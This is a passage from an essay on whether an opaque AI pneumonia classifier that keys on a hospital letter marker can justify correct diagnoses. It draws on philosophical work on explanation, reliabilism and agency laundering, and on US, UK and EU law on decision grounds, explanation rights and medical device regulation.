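One example is paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

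Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with an appeals judge. In American federal courts, she typically accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks the decision for legal errors. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but legally this doesn't matter if the reasons in the written opinion are sound. Babic and colleagues think we should treat a model in the same way, especially since people often don't know what drove their decisions either.

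They apply this to Tom, who wants to know why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would refer to his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the claims of other patients. It would also respect moral limits, such as a rule that race or religion must never count. The available explanation methods would be much less useful to Tom. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, much as a straight line can touch a curve at one point. Another patient would get a different formula, and the model uses neither of them.

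There are also practical arguments on this side. A doctor deciding whether to continue the antibiotics can use the fact that there is a shadow, but not the letter, which carries no information about the lungs. A patient who wants to contest the diagnosis has to produce evidence that she is well. Finding out whether the hospital treats similar patients alike requires comparing many decisions, because one explanation can't reveal a pattern.

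But when the doctor finds out about the letter, she learns that the model's output gave her no evidence from the film, so she still has to read it. A justification that mentioned only the shadow would leave her thinking she had two independent signs of pneumonia when she had only one.

### The bribed judge and the red sports car

Babic and colleagues allow an exception in the case of the appeals judge, saying in a footnote that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. This exception is hard to limit, because a judge who takes a bribe may still reach the right verdict and write a flawless opinion. If the bribe matters even then, some grounds undermine a decision however good the reasons for it are.

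The hospitals would then need to know whether the letter is more like a bribe or a former prosecutor's sympathies. The marker rule is closer to a bribe because it ignores the lungs altogether, and a bribe can replace the evidence, while sympathies affect how a judge weighs it. The comparison with an appeal also assumes that the trial judge heard the case and signed the opinion, but a radiologist who finds a shadow after the patient has complained is more like a clerk who writes an opinion for a judge who never attended the trial.

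Another of their examples is an algorithm for allocating organs. It is simple, transparent and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who learned about this rule would trust the algorithm less, so understanding an algorithm is not enough to trust it.

The example supports that conclusion, but it also counts against the view that a justification makes it unnecessary to know the grounds. If the algorithm had been opaque, people would have wrongly kept trusting it. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that learning how a process works can be enough to make someone distrust it, which is itself a good reason to find out what a model responds to.

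They could reply that the algorithm fails their other condition because it isn't reliable, but an ordinary test of reliability would probably miss the problem. Suppose 2% of patients drive red sports cars, and the algorithm treats 85.5% of them fairly, compared with 95% of other patients. The overall rate would still be 94.8%. Comparing these drivers with other patients would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to think of cars.

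A demand for justification might not expose it either. Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can usually be justified in more than one way. If the car moves a patient from 40th place in the queue to 44th, the hospital could probably defend either place by citing her age and her chances of surviving the operation.

In Babic and colleagues' influenza example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure may often miss sickness in Black patients. If the measure often misses sickness, Babic and colleagues say, the rule of treating the sickest may lose its force as a justification. They therefore allow a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcome. But if the process counts, the hospital needs evidence about what its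 model responds to, which removes much of their disagreement with those who demand explanations.

### What a later reading of the film can justify

The marker rule reports all 1,000 patients at hospital A as ill. Their films divide as follows:

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 640 | 160 |
| Healthy | 40 | 160 |

Requiring a justification is useful if a radiologist has to find it on the film *before* anyone treats the patient. She will find a shadow on 680 films, and 94% of those patients are ill. The diagnosis is then based on the shadow, and she can truthfully tell the patient so.

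If she checks the film only after a patient asks, she will find a shadow for 640 of the 800 patients whom the model correctly reported as ill. She will also find one for 40 of the 200 healthy patients it reported as ill, so some of the wrong diagnoses would seem justified. The other 160 ill patients were diagnosed correctly, but their films show no shadow to support the diagnosis. A shadow found afterwards is a good reason to continue treatment, but it can't have been the reason for starting it.

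The hospital must also justify its negative answers. At hospital B, the marker rule labels everyone healthy, including 80 ill patients with a shadow on the film. These patients need a justification more than the patient who recovered does, but they may not know they have a reason to ask for one.

### The case for explanations

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, first judges opaque models by the standard their defenders care about, which is results. A model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decision, because people make that decision with the model's help. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People helped by a system with 86% accuracy were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help. Those with help usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed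 with them.

People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess job candidates with the help of a model. Those whose model was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose model was 75% accurate. Spatola found that people who received only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than people who also received explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. A radiologist who was used to the marker rule might likewise keep relying on it after hospital A changed its admission policy.

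These experiments did not involve X-rays, and they support only part of Buijsman's case. As he reports, the usual explanation methods have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because the methods don't give people real understanding, and the participants were indeed no better at predicting what the systems would do. But only a few studies provide direct evidence that better explanations would help. The evidence against relying on accuracy alone is stronger.

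Explanations may also help people correct mistakes. A patient who accepts every fact in her record may still want to dispute the reasoning, but she can't if nobody can tell her what it was. Developers who don't know why a model went wrong will find it harder to prevent the same error in future.

Buijsman then collects *procedural* arguments, which would apply even if explanations did not improve results. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that people should have a chance to be heard even when this isn't needed to reach the right result. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests, both when planning how to deal with an institution and when holding it to account afterwards. Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan argues that a doctor who respects a patient's autonomy must be able to explain a diagnosis.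 Lazar holds that, for political legitimacy, those who exercise power through AI systems need to explain themselves to the people subject to it.

These arguments seem to fit a rejected loan better than a successful treatment, since the recovered patient has no decision to overturn. But she had to agree to the antibiotics before anyone knew whether the diagnosis was right. If the doctor told her that the X-ray showed pneumonia, he misled her about the evidence, even though she recovered.

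She could also complain that nobody had considered her case. Every patient at hospital A received the same output, so nothing about her body affected it. The result of a blood test does depend on her blood, even though the test doesn't consider her as a person either. A patient can reasonably expect a diagnosis to depend on something about her, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

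Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on what kind of thing makes it, so a harmless recommendation needs none. One purpose of an explanation is to make sure that the decision doesn't rest on inappropriate considerations, which for Robbins include unethical ones, such as race, and irrelevant ones, such as an astrological sign. He also points out that someone who is wrongly refused a loan may not realise it and so may never ask for an explanation. A patient whose treatment worked has even less reason to ask.

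Robbins concludes that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. He argues that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know what should count without knowing how much. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by their college grades and a test score, but still need a model to find the best way to combine them. The pneumonia classifier is another problem for Robbins, because doctors can agree that a lung shadow should count without being able to write a program that recognises one.

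Buijsman offers a way to keep using opaque models. People must be able to explain the final decision, he argues, but they need not explain the model if it has a suitably limited part in the process. He gives three examples:

- a system for sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors diagnose the patient from the results
- in breast screening, a radiologist and a model examine the images independently, and the patient has further tests if either of them sees a possible cancer
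- an insurer's model approves some claims automatically, and an employee judges the rest without its help

The two hospitals could adopt the screening arrangement, with the radiologist recording her own reading before she sees the model's output. She could then cite the shadow as the grounds for her diagnosis, even if the model had relied on the letter.

The arrangement doesn't make the letter harmless. The marker rule would send every patient at hospital A for further tests, while at hospital B the radiologist alone would choose who needed them. The insurance example has a similar weakness. Buijsman says that nobody needs to contest an approved claim, but a customer might object if her claim waited for an employee because of her postcode, even if the insurer eventually paid it. The order in which people receive attention is also a decision and may need its own explanation.

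### True beliefs that could easily have been false

The hospital's doctors correctly believed that the patient had pneumonia. Whether they were justified in believing it is a separate question from whether they were justified in acting on it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use this distinction to divide the dispute into a question about belief and a question about action.

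*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain that process. An expert birdwatcher can be justified in identifying a flycatcher at a glance, even if she can't explain how she recognized it. A novice who guesses the same species is right but not justified. Smart and colleagues think a reliable classifier can justify a belief in the same way.

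They deny that reliability can justify a decision with serious consequences for someone. People must also be able to contest such a decision, and somebody must answer for it. An opaque model provides neither, so institutions have to build human procedures around it. This could also satisfy Buijsman, provided the people involved have their own grounds for the decision and do more than approve the model's output.

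Eva Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2025 that an opaque system can also undermine a doctor's knowledge. A belief may be true and justified and still be *unsafe*, meaning that it could easily have been false. The patient's doctors relied on a method that was wrong about one in five of the patients at hospital A, and they would have believed the same about her if she had been healthy. A doctor who doesn't know what a model responds to can't tell how easily it might have misled her.

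Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they often land in pools of oil and get stuck. Following polarised light works well where there is no oil, just as following the letter works while hospital A's admission policy stays the same.

However, safety does not separate acceptable grounds from unacceptable ones. At hospital B, a shadow is a legitimate sign of pneumonia, but 180 of the 260 patients with a shadow are healthy, so a doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from the shadow alone could easily be wrong. An illegitimate ground, on the other hand, might be extremely reliable. The argument does give doctors a reason to say "probably" when they report a diagnosis, and to find out what the probability depends on.

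### Three versions of the case

The letter may be unreliable, uninformative or impermissible, and the arguments give different verdicts in each case. Suppose the patient is ill, the marker rule says so and the treatment works in three versions of the story:

- *Unreliable:* A month after she recovers, hospital A starts to X-ray every patient on admission, and the letter stops predicting pneumonia.
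- *Reliable but uninformative:* The mix of patients never changes, but her doctor already knows that four in five patients at hospital A have pneumonia.
- *Reliable but impermissible:* The letters show the patient's religion, and radiographers add them for the chaplain. Members of community A live in damp housing and will go on having more pneumonia than members of community B. The radiologist works in another building and doesn't know the patients' religion.

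In the last version, the numbers for the two communities are the same as those for the two hospitals. Applied to these cases, the positions come out roughly as follows:

| Version | Safety argument | Babic and colleagues | Buijsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | The belief could easily have been false | The treatment was justified, but trust in the model was not | Failure |
| Uninformative | No objection to believing that she is *probably* ill | No failure if treating everyone is justified | Failure, unless the hospital gives the local rate as its ground |
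| Impermissible | No objection to believing that she is *probably* ill | Depends on whether the justification must cover the process | Failure |

Everyone can object to the unreliable letter, but for different reasons. If the decision is judged only by whether the patient needed treatment, it was fine, and the hospital's mistake was adopting the model. On the procedural view, the hospital also failed the patient because it could not tell her what the diagnosis was based on.

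The uninformative letter is a failure because it presents a fact about the hospital as a finding about the patient. A hospital where 80% of patients have pneumonia might reasonably give antibiotics to all of them until better tests come back, if the drugs are safe enough. It could truthfully tell the patient that most people who come there with her symptoms have pneumonia. That would be an acceptable reason to treat her, but not to say that her X-ray showed pneumonia.

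That mistake can also affect decisions. A doctor who takes the output as evidence from the film counts the local rate twice, and may then feel sure enough to stop looking for other causes.

The positions differ most sharply over religion. Babic and colleagues say that we may hold that race, ethnicity or religion should never enter into the decision about a kidney, whatever the consequences. That rule restricts what goes into a decision, so to show that it has kept the rule, the hospital would have to change the letters and see whether the diagnosis changed. Showing that the patient really was ill wouldn't be enough.

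If Babic and colleagues held instead that good reasons for the outcome are enough, they would have to say that the hospital had not wronged this patient. The person with a complaint would be an ill member of community B whose film looked the same and whom the hospital sent home. An audit could discover that injustice without examining the model's grounds, because the rule misses all the ill patients in community B and none in the other community.

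But the audit works only because the letter sometimes predicts wrongly. If it predicted perfectly, there would be no errors to compare, and the hospital would still be sorting patients by religion. People who object to that can't appeal to outcomes. They have to argue that a hospital that forbids a ground for decisions owes it to every patient, including those who benefit, not to decide on that ground. This seems right, because patients have no assurance about how the hospital will decide if it can ignore the prohibition whenever the result is good.

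### Who has to answer

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship to explain what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person must have had a relevant duty, as a captain has for the ship's safety. Something the person did or failed to do must be a key part of the explanation of the outcome. The person must also have had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant information. Others may then ask the responsible person for reasons and intentions.

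In the pneumonia case, at least three parties meet these conditions to some degree:

| | Duty | Contribution | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To supply a model that does what its description claims | Trained the model on the pooled films | That changing the letter changes the diagnosis |
| Hospital | To choose sound methods of diagnosis | Adopted the model and let staff pass on its output | Why the letter goes with illness, and how the model performs at each hospital |
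| Radiologist | To give the doctors an honest reading of the film | Passed on the output as a finding | That she had not read the film, and that the model never cleared anyone |

The developer could have found the shortcut by swapping the letters, and the problem was foreseeable, since Zech and colleagues described a similar one in 2018. But the developer may not know how hospital A selects patients for X-rays. The hospital knows its admission policy but may not know that the model responds to the letter. Each could truthfully say that it lacked information the other had, but that wouldn't excuse it if it had never asked.

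Although the radiologist can't inspect the training data, she can notice that a model following the marker rule reports every patient at hospital A as ill. A perfect model would have only about a 1% chance of reporting twenty patients in a row there as ill, so she might have become suspicious within a day or two. How far she is to blame for missing the pattern depends partly on whether the hospital gave her enough time to read the films.

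The hospital has to answer to the patient because it decided to treat the model's output as a diagnosis. It may demand explanations from the developer and the radiologist, but referring the patient to them doesn't meet its own obligation to her. The developer must give the hospital its test results, including unfavorable ones. The radiologist has to answer for presenting the model's output as a reading of the film. If the developer had hidden the letter test, it would bear much more of the blame, but the hospital would still have to explain why it let staff pass on a diagnosis from a film that nobody had read.

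### Agency laundering

An institution can also use a model to avoid giving an account. Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with mixing illegal money into the income of a legal business. Their definition has five conditions:

1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain domain.
2. They give another person, organisation or process part of the causal responsibility for what happens in it.
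3. They credit it with qualities such as neutrality, relevance or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they caused the results themselves.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for events for which they are responsible.

In their introductory example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" and has the authority to do so. To avoid a quarrel, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When colleagues complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues assume that abolishing the subject was permissible, but the chair still wrongs her colleagues because they can no longer ask her for her real reasons. So laundering doesn't require a bad decision, and it can occur when a diagnosis is correct.

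Suppose the hospital's managers have seen the results of changing the letters but keep the model because it scores 85%. When the patient asks about her diagnosis, they tell her that a system with a good test record reported pneumonia, and they show her the shadow that a radiologist has since found. All of this is true, but she will naturally conclude that the system detected the shadow. Their justification has hidden the ground for the decision, and all five conditions hold.

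The Houston school district similarly used a statistical system called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that students' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. The district told teachers they were ineffective, although their EVAAS scores were poor evidence of this. In the same way, the hospital's figure of 85% measures how often the model's output matches the diagnosis, not whether the model has detected anything in the lungs.

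Not all delegation is laundering. In a variation on the university example, the chair expects any committee to abolish the subject but appoints one because she believes in democratic government. She then need only explain to her colleagues why she appointed it. A hospital could likewise delegate honestly to a model if it had tested what the model responds to, published the result and named someone to answer questions.

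A hospital that praises its model in good faith but has never checked it is a less clear case. Rubel and colleagues argue that Facebook laundered its agency when its automated system let advertisers target anti-Semites, even if the company was only negligent. This stretches the term well beyond the chair's deliberate sham, but it fits the patient's position, because she cannot learn the real ground for the decision whether the managers hid it or never looked for it.

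Babic and colleagues would not defend the managers' answer. They recognise that people can produce false justifications, and they say that an account is worse to the extent that it misleads. They also want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine should do the moral reasoning. Their proposal would be harder to abuse if every justification had to state who found the reason and when. The hospital would then have to tell the patient that a radiologist found the shadow after she had recovered, that nobody had read the film when the doctors prescribed the antibiotics, and that the model had responded to the letter in the corner. She would then know that there was no acceptable ground for the original diagnosis.

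## What the law asks about the grounds of a decision

The patient at hospital A would probably lose an ordinary negligence claim, because she would have to show that the hospital's carelessness harmed her, and the antibiotics cured her. In other branches of law, the grounds of a decision matter as well as its result, but the rules differ on whether a good reason found later can justify the decision.

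### American agencies and the reasons they gave

When American courts review a government agency's order, they hold the agency to the grounds it relied on at the time. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but gave the managers only what they had paid for those shares, plus 4% interest. The SEC had found no fraud, but it believed that the courts already forbade managers to trade in these circumstances.

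The Supreme Court replied that the courts had no such rule. The SEC then defended its order on a different ground, arguing from its long experience of reorganisations that managers had too much control over when they took place. The Court accepted that findings of this kind might have justified the order, but the SEC had not made them. The Court said it had to judge the SEC's action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

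Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the Court was sending the case back merely so that the SEC could reword its opinion. The SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The 1943 judgment kept a more lenient rule for lower courts. If a trial court reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, the appeals court normally affirms it, because it can supply the right reason itself and returning the case would waste time. But Congress gives some policy choices to an agency alone, and a court can't make them for the agency. Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court is lenient with Congress too, and regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated. So when Babic and colleagues compared a model to a trial judge on appeal, they chose a decision-maker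 whom the law treats leniently.

The example needs an agency order in place of the private hospital's diagnosis. Suppose a federal health agency bars the patient from her job in a care home until she recovers, and its only stated reason is that the hospital's software reported pneumonia. She is ill, so the order is correct, but she loses wages and challenges it. If she proves that the software responded only to the letter A, the agency can't defend the order in court by citing a shadow that a radiologist has found since. It would have to reconsider the case, and could then issue the same order because of the shadow.

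*Chenery* helps less when an agency gives a good reason that was not its real one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids suspected that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected their products under a strict test from an internal memorandum. The FDA said that the memorandum had played no part. The Court would not question this statement without strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. Courts occasionally find such evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because it found the government's official explanation contrived.

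### When sending the case back would be pointless

The e-cigarette case also raised the question of whether a court should overlook an error that did not affect the decision. The FDA had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping the products away from children would be critical, then decided the applications without considering those plans. It argued that the omission was harmless because it had later rejected other companies' applications after reading materially the same plans. American law requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial, but the appeals court held that an agency must reconsider after an error unless the law required it to reach the same decision.

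The U.S. Supreme Court found this too strict. A court does not have to send a case back to the agency if the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or substance of the decision, for example when the agency made many factual findings and only one was unsound. But the Court suspected that the FDA's test was too generous to agencies. It quoted with approval Judge Henry Friendly's view that a court should generally send a case back even when there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result by other reasoning. The Court declined to decide exactly which errors require sending a case back.

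The care-home order would not qualify for the exception, because the letter was the software's only basis for reporting pneumonia. If the agency had also relied on a laboratory test that was enough by itself to justify the order, a court might let the order stand.

### Irrelevant considerations in English law

English courts can quash a public body's decision if it took into account something legally irrelevant. The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019) concerned a company that had applied to put up a wind turbine on a Gloucestershire farm and promised an annual donation to a local community fund. The council counted the donation in the turbine's favour and granted permission. Peter Wright, a local resident, challenged the decision, and the High Court quashed the permission.

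The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed. A planning authority may count a benefit only if it serves a planning purpose and relates fairly and reasonably to the development. The donation met neither condition because it did not affect how anyone would use the land. It was an inducement, and nobody may buy planning permission. The farm may have been an excellent place for a turbine, but the judges did not have to decide whether it was.

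A decision can stand even if the decision-maker took an irrelevant factor into account. In *FDA and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2012), a case brought by trade unions, the Court of Appeal said that a decision survives if the irrelevant factor was insignificant. Exceptionally, it can survive even if the factor was substantial, provided the decision-maker would clearly have reached the same conclusion without it. Under *Regina v Broadcasting Complaints Commission, ex parte Owen* (1985), when a body gives several separate reasons and one is bad, the court will not interfere if it is satisfied that the others would have led to precisely the same decision.

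Parliament then made it easier for public bodies to rely on this argument. Under the older test, a court could refuse a remedy only if the result would inevitably have been the same. Since April 2015, under the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different. It can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

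Judges still apply this cautiously. In the Court of Appeal's *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a woman from St Lucia had applied to stay permanently under a scheme for long-settled Commonwealth citizens and their children. The Home Office refused because she hadn't lived in Britain continuously, without considering whether to waive that requirement. A High Court judge found this unlawful but refused a remedy because he thought the Home Office would very probably have turned her down anyway. The Court of Appeal held that he was wrong because he had assessed the merits of a choice that belonged to the Home Office. A court should ask how the error affected the process the official followed, not predict what a lawful process would have produced.

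The argument works better when the good grounds were already part of the decision. In *J's Supermarket v Home Office*, reported in Solicitors Journal, the Home Office had revoked a company's licence to sponsor foreign workers, partly because of a finding that the courts rejected. The revocation stood because the Home Office's other findings, about recruitment failures and staff turnover, were enough to justify it.

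Suppose an English public body had made the care-home order. A court would first have to accept that a feature used by the software counts as something the body took into account. If it did, changing the letter on the patient's film would help show what effect the error had. In the model that uses both the letter and the shadow, changing A to B lowers her predicted chance of pneumonia from 94% to 31%, which is below the 40% cut-off even though her film has a shadow. That reverses her diagnosis, so the body could hardly claim that the outcome was highly likely to be the same without the error. Under the marker rule, the letter is the only ground for the diagnosis. But if changing the letter did not change the diagnosis, the court would probably uphold the order.

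The public body would also need to know what its model responds to. In earlier cases that the Court of Appeal cited, judges said that a body relying on the 2015 rule should explain in proper evidence how it made the decision, and a statement that the software reported pneumonia would not explain much.

### Forbidden grounds and mixed motives

Discrimination law lists grounds that people may not use, so a decision can be unlawful even if another ground would have supported it. American lawyers call a case that involves both lawful and unlawful grounds a *mixed-motive* case. *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) concerned an accounting firm that had held back Ann Hopkins's promotion to partner. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and some objected that she was not feminine enough. The Supreme Court held that an employer could escape liability by proving that it would have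 made the same decision without considering sex.

Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in its decision, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without that factor has still broken the law. A court can then declare the violation, order the employer to stop and make it pay legal fees, but can't award damages or order it to hire or reinstate anyone.

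Other American laws set a stricter test, under which the plaintiff must prove that the forbidden ground made the difference. The Supreme Court has applied this test to claims of age discrimination (*Gross*, 2009), retaliation against employees who complain (*Nassar*, 2013) and racial discrimination in contracts (*Comcast*, 2020). A claim can fail if a second ground would have been enough by itself to produce the same decision.

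The law treats a good reason differently if it was discovered afterwards, as in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). A newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit the paper learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that. The Supreme Court held that the paper could not have acted on something it didn't know. The discovery could reduce what she recovered but could not make the dismissal lawful. Likewise, the shadow that the radiologist found after the patient complained could not have been a ground for the original decision.

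Under British law, people can also be liable for discrimination they never intended. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated by sex because the pension age it used as its criterion was itself discriminatory. By the same reasoning, a radiologist's not knowing that the letters stand for a religion would not be a defence for the hospital.

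If the letters in the example show religion, the British Equality Act 2010 would therefore be a serious problem for the hospital, because it prohibits religious discrimination in services. But a person claiming direct discrimination must show less favourable treatment, and the recovered patient would struggle to do so because she got the treatment she needed. An ill member of community B whom the hospital sent home would have a much stronger claim, and so might a healthy member of community A who took antibiotics unnecessarily.

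The 1991 amendment concerns employment, so American patients would have to rely on other laws. The main federal law against discrimination in health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not religion. A 2024 regulation under it required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring any of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This is fairly close to a duty to look for one kind of illegitimate feature, though it wouldn't cover a letter that shows only which hospital took the film.

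### Rights to an explanation

Some laws give people a right to learn the grounds for a decision without first proving it was unlawful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her.

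The EU Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A description of every step would not be enough, nor would a complicated formula, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

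This right best fits the recovered patient, because it doesn't depend on an unfavourable or mistaken decision. She would have to show that the decision was automated and affected her significantly. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. That reasoning could apply here, because the radiologist passed on the software's output without adding anything of her own. If the right applied, the hospital would have to tell the patient about the letter rather than show her the shadow. "With a B on your film, the software would have reported no pneumonia" is the kind of information the court had in mind. If the hospital didn't tell her this, its fault would be a failure to explain, and her diagnosis would stand.

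Article 86 of the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't help her. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. But it covers only decisions that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and that are based on systems from a particular list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under a separate part of the Act, for regulated products, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

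The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Act's duties on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether anyone may rely on it before December 2027.

American lenders already have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one. A lender that refused someone because of the age of her car must say so, even if she can't see what her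 car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain why the factor counted against her.

If this legal duty applied to diagnoses, a hospital would have to tell a patient whom the marker rule had wrongly cleared, in writing, that the reason was "the letter on your film". That would satisfy the duty, which requires a lender to disclose a silly reason but doesn't forbid using it. A patient whose pneumonia the model found would receive no explanation, because the duty applies only to refusals and other unfavourable decisions.

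### Evidence that regulators require for medical devices

Medical device regulators assess whether software works well enough across many patients, so they have no reason to fault a single correct diagnosis. They could still stop the pneumonia classifier before it was used on the patient. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For several kinds of software that analyse medical images, federal regulations also require performance tests on enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the hospital acquired the image.

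A developer who took that seriously would report results for each hospital and each type of X-ray machine. Within either hospital, the marker rule would rank patients no better than chance, and no regulator should accept that. But the developer has to recognise the hospital as a relevant subgroup. Even then, a model that uses both the letter and the shadow would have a respectable AUC within each hospital. That model clears everyone at hospital B and nobody at hospital A, so the developer would also have to compare its errors between the hospitals to see that it relies on the letter.

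Guidance goes somewhat further. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The agencies advise developers to keep training and test data independent, taking into account the patients, the site and how the images were acquired. Testing at a third hospital would follow that advice.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as its maker intends. The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to examine training and test data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and to make the systems accurate and robust. These duties start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

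None of these device rules expressly requires a developer to change a suspect feature and see whether the diagnosis changes. A hospital that wants this test must therefore require it in its contract with the developer or run it itself. The rules also don't require a data audit with a tool such as G-AUDIT, although FDA researchers helped develop it.
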